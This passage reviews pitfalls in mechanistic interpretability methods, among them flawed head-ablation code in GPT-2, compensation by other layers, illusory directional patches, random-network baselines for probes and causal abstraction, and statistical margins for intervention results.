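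When units were forced on, the effect depended on the surroundings. The same 20 units added doors to buildings, each in a style that suited the building, but could not add one to a tree or the sky, evidently because later layers suppressed the signal. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports a related effect in pictures of churches, where removing the tree units made the GAN draw the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. The picture after an ablation therefore shows what the rest of the network does without the units, which may include filling the gap with something else.

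Bau and colleagues also found 20 units that tended to be active in images with visible flaws. Turning them off lowered a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14. Turning off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for images made with the random units turned off.

The random control rules out the possibility that removing any 20 units helps. However, the researchers tested images on which the flawed units were highly active, and the random units may have been mostly inactive on them. Removing 20 equally active units would have been a stricter control.

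### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, checked existing code that was supposed to remove one attention head. In a transformer, each attention block joins its heads' outputs into one list and multiplies it by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes them together. The code set part of the block's output to zero after this mixing.

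Suppose two heads output 2 and 1, and the projection returns their sum and their difference, (3, 1). Zeroing the first head before the projection gives (1, −1), which correctly removes only that head's contribution. Zeroing the first number after the projection gives (0, 1), which removes part of both heads' contributions.

Huang compared the two versions on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads. In the test task, the input was four words followed by the first three again, and the model had to predict the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the faulty and corrected versions had a correlation of 0.057. The five heads with the largest effects in one version included none of the top five in the other.

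Huang measured the effects of ablation by the log probability the model gave to the correct answer, rather than by accuracy. GPT-2 was right on 99.5% of the copying examples, so ablating a head could make the model much less confident without changing many answers. Huang also used a set of addition problems to check whether the effects were specific to copying. The model got all of these wrong, so its accuracy could not fall any further.

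Huang used 100 copying examples to choose the five heads with the largest effects and another 100 to test them. The controls were 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets of other heads from the same layers as the chosen ones.

| Heads | Average loss of log-probability on new examples | Middle 90% of control sets |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
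| Sets from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A loss of 0.412 means the probability of the correct word typically fell by about a third. No control set did as much damage. This is good evidence that the effect is repeatable, but the test was easy to pass. The heads ranked almost the same in importance on both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so the top five from one half were bound to beat nearly every random set on the other. Heads in an untrained network might also pass if some of them consistently affected the output more than others.

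The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is weak. On average, removing them affected copying by 0.139 more than addition, so it must also have lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27. About 8% of random sets showed a difference at least as large. In a rerun with 500 examples, the difference fell to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. The smaller model DistilGPT2 showed a specific effect, but Huang did not test any other type of model.

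Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, which supply information to all the later ones, so general damage is a plausible explanation. Huang also removed the heads one at a time and averaged the results, which doesn't show the effect of removing all five together. Because the experiment used only zero ablation, some of the loss could come from removing a constant, as with the unit that is always 5. Huang recommends mean ablation or patching as a further check.

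### When other parts compensate

A part can matter in the intact network even if removing it has little effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, from which the model computes its scores for the next word. Researchers used this structure to measure each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred word. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer's output is replaced and all later layers respond. They took the replacement outputs from 15 other prompts.

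One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. If *d* is the ablated layer's direct contribution and *c* is the change in the later layers' contributions, then

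$$\text{fall in score}=d-c$$

In the middle layers, *c* was about 70% of *d*, so ablating a layer that had added 2 points to the score would lower the score by only about 0.6.

Part of the compensation came from a change in some later layers rather than from a backup taking over. These layers normally lower the preferred word's score, and they lowered it less once the ablation had reduced it. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23, this effect accounted for almost all of the response.

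Earlier researchers had seen backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units. McGrath and colleagues say they disproved this, because their model compensated for ablations despite being trained without dropout. This shows that dropout isn't necessary for compensation, but it may still contribute in models trained with it.

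A weak ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a part is unimportant. Removing several parts together can reveal a backup, and so can switching a part on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two units, *A* and *B*, both copy the input *X*, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing just one of them doesn't change the output. The output also stays correct if researchers keep only *A*, only *B* or both and ablate everything else, so all three explanations pass this test.

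Setting *A* to 1 when *X* is 0 turns the output on, contrary to the explanation that includes only *B*. Setting *B* to 1 rules out the explanation that includes only *A*, leaving the one that includes both units. The interventions to try are obvious in such a small network, but in a large one the backup may work only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance where to look.

### Patching a direction can open an unused path

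Networks may store a feature in a combination of units, so researchers sometimes patch one direction in a layer's activations instead of the whole layer. If *v* is a direction of length one, and *h_A* and *h_B* are the activations on prompts A and B, the patched activation is

$$h_B+\big(v\cdot h_A-v\cdot h_B\big)\,v$$

Patching along a direction *v* replaces the part of the activation *h_B* that lies along *v* and keeps the rest. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the output exactly as predicted even when the model does not normally use that direction.

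Suppose a layer has two activations, (*h₁*, *h₂*). The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later layer uses it. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is 0 on both prompts. The output is *s* + 2*h₂*, where *s* comes from elsewhere in the network and is 1 on A and −1 on B. The model therefore outputs 1 on A and −1 on B, and this layer contributes nothing to the difference.

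| Patched from A into B | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| *h₁* only | (1, 0) | −1 |
| *h₂* only | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Whole layer | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Patching the diagonal direction gives the output for A. The value along this direction differs between the prompts only because of *h₁*, and it affects the output only because of *h₂*. The patch has activated an unused path, and a researcher could easily mistake this for finding where the model stores the feature.

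Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in a real model. The task was to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. They used gradient descent to find a direction in an MLP layer (a layer that processes each position separately) that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing. MLP layers are especially prone to this illusion because many directions in their hidden activations have no effect on the output of the layer's final step. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that did faithfully encode the order of the names, and they argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

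The illusion may also explain why a small change to a layer's weights can replace a fact in a language model even if the layer doesn't seem to store that fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so the edit may work by activating a path the model doesn't normally use.

Mathematically, one could equally well say that the layer in the example does encode the feature, in two directions that cancel. Patching (1, 1)/√2 raises the output by 2 and patching (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 2, so patching both does nothing. Makelov and colleagues consider this description implausible because their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts would contain such a pair.

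Based on the table, a useful check is to patch the whole layer as well as the direction. If only the direction has an effect, the result may be an illusion. But compensation can also hide the effect of patching the whole layer, so the check is not conclusive.

### The same patch, scored twice

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Zhang and Nanda showed in 2024 that the results of activation patching are sensitive to how researchers set up the experiment. The choice of score is one example. A common one measures how much of the difference between two prompts the patch recovers:

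$$\text{recovery}=\frac{S_{\text{patched}}-S_B}{S_A-S_B}$$

Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.90 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, 0.01 on the Colosseum prompt and 0.10 after patching. The recovery is 0.09/0.89, or 10%, if *S* is the probability, and 51% if *S* is its logarithm. One researcher could therefore call the part minor and another call it major from the same patch, without either making a mistake. A ranking of parts is hard to interpret unless it holds for both scores.

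### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

The weight-randomisation test for saliency maps extends naturally to other methods, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues. The paper is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis falsely detected brain activity related to the people's emotions because it had not corrected for the number of comparisons.

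The paper recommends a statistical test. If *T* measures how well the explanation fits, and the researchers repeat the analysis on *B* random networks, then

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks with } T \text{ at least as high}}{B+1}$$

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01. The paper overstates when it says that no false findings from random networks can remain if every weight is random, because at the usual threshold of 0.05, up to one random network in twenty would still pass. Testing many layers gives each network more chances to pass.

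The paper applied this test to probes, classifiers that predict a property from a layer's activations:

| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer does better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Much larger differences | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
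| Location of a place | Pythia-160M | Much better | The final layers are significantly better |

A random network can do well because it still receives the words. In the film-review test, random weights generally give different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words occur in positive reviews. For the locations, the paper kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and a probe after the random layers still explained 38%.

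The trained layers may still contain the information, but guessing is the wrong baseline for a claim that the network computed it. The improvement over a random network is better evidence of what training added.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents from the text that activates it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights.

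As with probes, some of these features may be real. A random network can have a feature that responds to one word, because the word is in the input. But such a feature doesn't show what the network learned, so an interpretable label is weak evidence that a feature affects the model's behaviour. A stronger test would be to ablate the feature in the trained model and compare the effect with that of ablating other features that are active equally often.

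### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers use causal abstraction to test a more ambitious claim, that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They propose a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. They then set a variable to the value it takes on another input, make the corresponding change inside the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. The proportion of cases in which they do is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

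This sounds like strong evidence, but it depends on what maps the researchers allow. Consider a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and one hidden value, 0.3*x₁* + 0.7*x₂*. The output is 1 if the hidden value is at least 0.95. Two algorithms could describe it:

- **First algorithm:** record *x₁* and *x₂*, and output 1 if both are 1.
- **Second algorithm:** record whether the inputs are equal and whether *x₁* is 1, and output 1 if both are true.

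| Input | Hidden value | Variables in the first algorithm | Variables in the second algorithm | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.7 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Suppose we use the table as the map. For the input (1, 0), the second algorithm's variables are 0 and 1. Replacing the first variable with its value from (0, 0) changes them to 1 and 1, which corresponds to a hidden value of 1 and an output of 1, as the algorithm predicts. Every such replacement works for both algorithms, so both have 100% accuracy, although only one of them checks whether the inputs are equal.

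The fit comes mostly from the map rather than the network. A random network also tends to give different inputs different hidden values, so a sufficiently flexible map may fit an algorithm to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks.

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In the example, no linear map can turn one hidden value into two variables that change independently, so this rule would reject both algorithms. But it would also miss a real algorithm if the network stored its variables in a more complicated way. Running the same search on random networks would show how much of the accuracy comes from the map's flexibility.

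In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested over 30 measures of whether an explanation is valid. They used ten artificial systems with known explanations, and created invalid explanations by altering either the system or the explanation. Only causal measures reliably distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones, and only if they also intervened on the parts the explanation left out. An explanation that names ten neurons implies that the others don't matter, and interchange-intervention accuracy does not by itself test this. It also checks only the outputs, so it can miss errors in the intermediate steps of the proposed algorithm.

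Méloux and colleagues propose a measure called causal abstraction error, which includes interventions on the omitted parts. The measure passed every test and sometimes needed only 30 interventions. But they built the map for each system by hand, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the problem in the example, where someone searches for a map until one fits.

### Stating what the claim assumes

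Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions that connect their measurements to their conclusions. In statistics, a causal claim is identified if the evidence and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible answer. Economists usually have to state such assumptions because they cannot rerun an economy. Researchers can rerun a network, so the effect of a particular patch is not in doubt, but they still need assumptions to get from "this patch changed the output" to "this is how the model does it".

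Several of the assumptions that Lin and Liu list match failures described above:

| Method | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen parts include every path that matters | Other parts compensate |
| Activation patching | The patch does not open an unused path | The patched direction combines two unrelated ones |
| Sparse autoencoders | The dictionary contains the features the model uses | A different dictionary gives different features |
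| Causal abstraction | The search finds a real correspondence | A flexible map fits a random network |

Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues as evidence that the assumption fails for sparse autoencoders. In that study, about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, but not that the features the two dictionaries share are arbitrary.

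They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For example, a paper that patches a direction could state the assumption that the patch doesn't open a path the model doesn't normally use, and test it by patching the whole layer.

None of the ten papers examined had a section on identification assumptions. Five used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating what else the claim required, and three did so in part. The papers were chosen deliberately, so these figures don't show how common the problem is.

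They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had such a section. But the two judges saw only the papers' titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found a section in the main text. The judges also agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper had disclosed its assumptions. The argument that researchers should state their assumptions is stronger than this evidence that they don't, because it follows from examples in which a successful intervention supports the wrong conclusion.

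### Putting error bars on interventions

Even a well-chosen intervention gives an uncertain result if researchers try it on only a few inputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that they first state which inputs and interventions a claim covers, then estimate the average score over them:

$$\theta=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,I}\big[Y(x,I)\big]$$

Here *I* is an intervention and *Y* is a score between 0 and 1, such as the recovery from a patch. The choice of interventions is part of the claim, because a simplified model might match the original when each internal variable has a 10% chance of being replaced but not when the chance is 50%.

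If researchers fix the number of tests *n* in advance, the true average lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of their estimate with probability at least 1 − *δ*. With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043. Two methods that score 0.91 and 0.93 would then be too close to rank from these margins alone.

This margin is not valid if researchers keep checking the results and stop when they like what they see. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often researchers check. The simplest version widens the margin after 1,000 tests to 0.095. Another version, which takes advantage of results that vary little, needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

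Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions where an explanation seems to fail. A plain average would then exaggerate the failures, so Asiaee weights each result. An intervention tried twice as often as planned counts half as much each time. This lets researchers search for counterexamples and still estimate the average they set out to measure.

Asiaee tested the approach on simplified versions of MNIST networks and on groups of heads in GPT-2 small. The approach confirmed some claims of high fidelity and showed that some apparent differences between methods could be due to chance.

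An estimate can have a narrow margin even when the intervention is wrong. Huang's faulty code, for example, would precisely estimate the wrong quantity. The score can also introduce a bias. Asiaee sets negative recoveries to zero to keep the score between 0 and 1. If a patch has a recovery of 0.2 on half of the prompts and −0.2 on the other half, the true average is zero, but the reported average is 0.1. With enough tests, the method would certify that the patch has a positive effect. Rescaling the whole range of possible recoveries to between 0 and 1 would avoid this.
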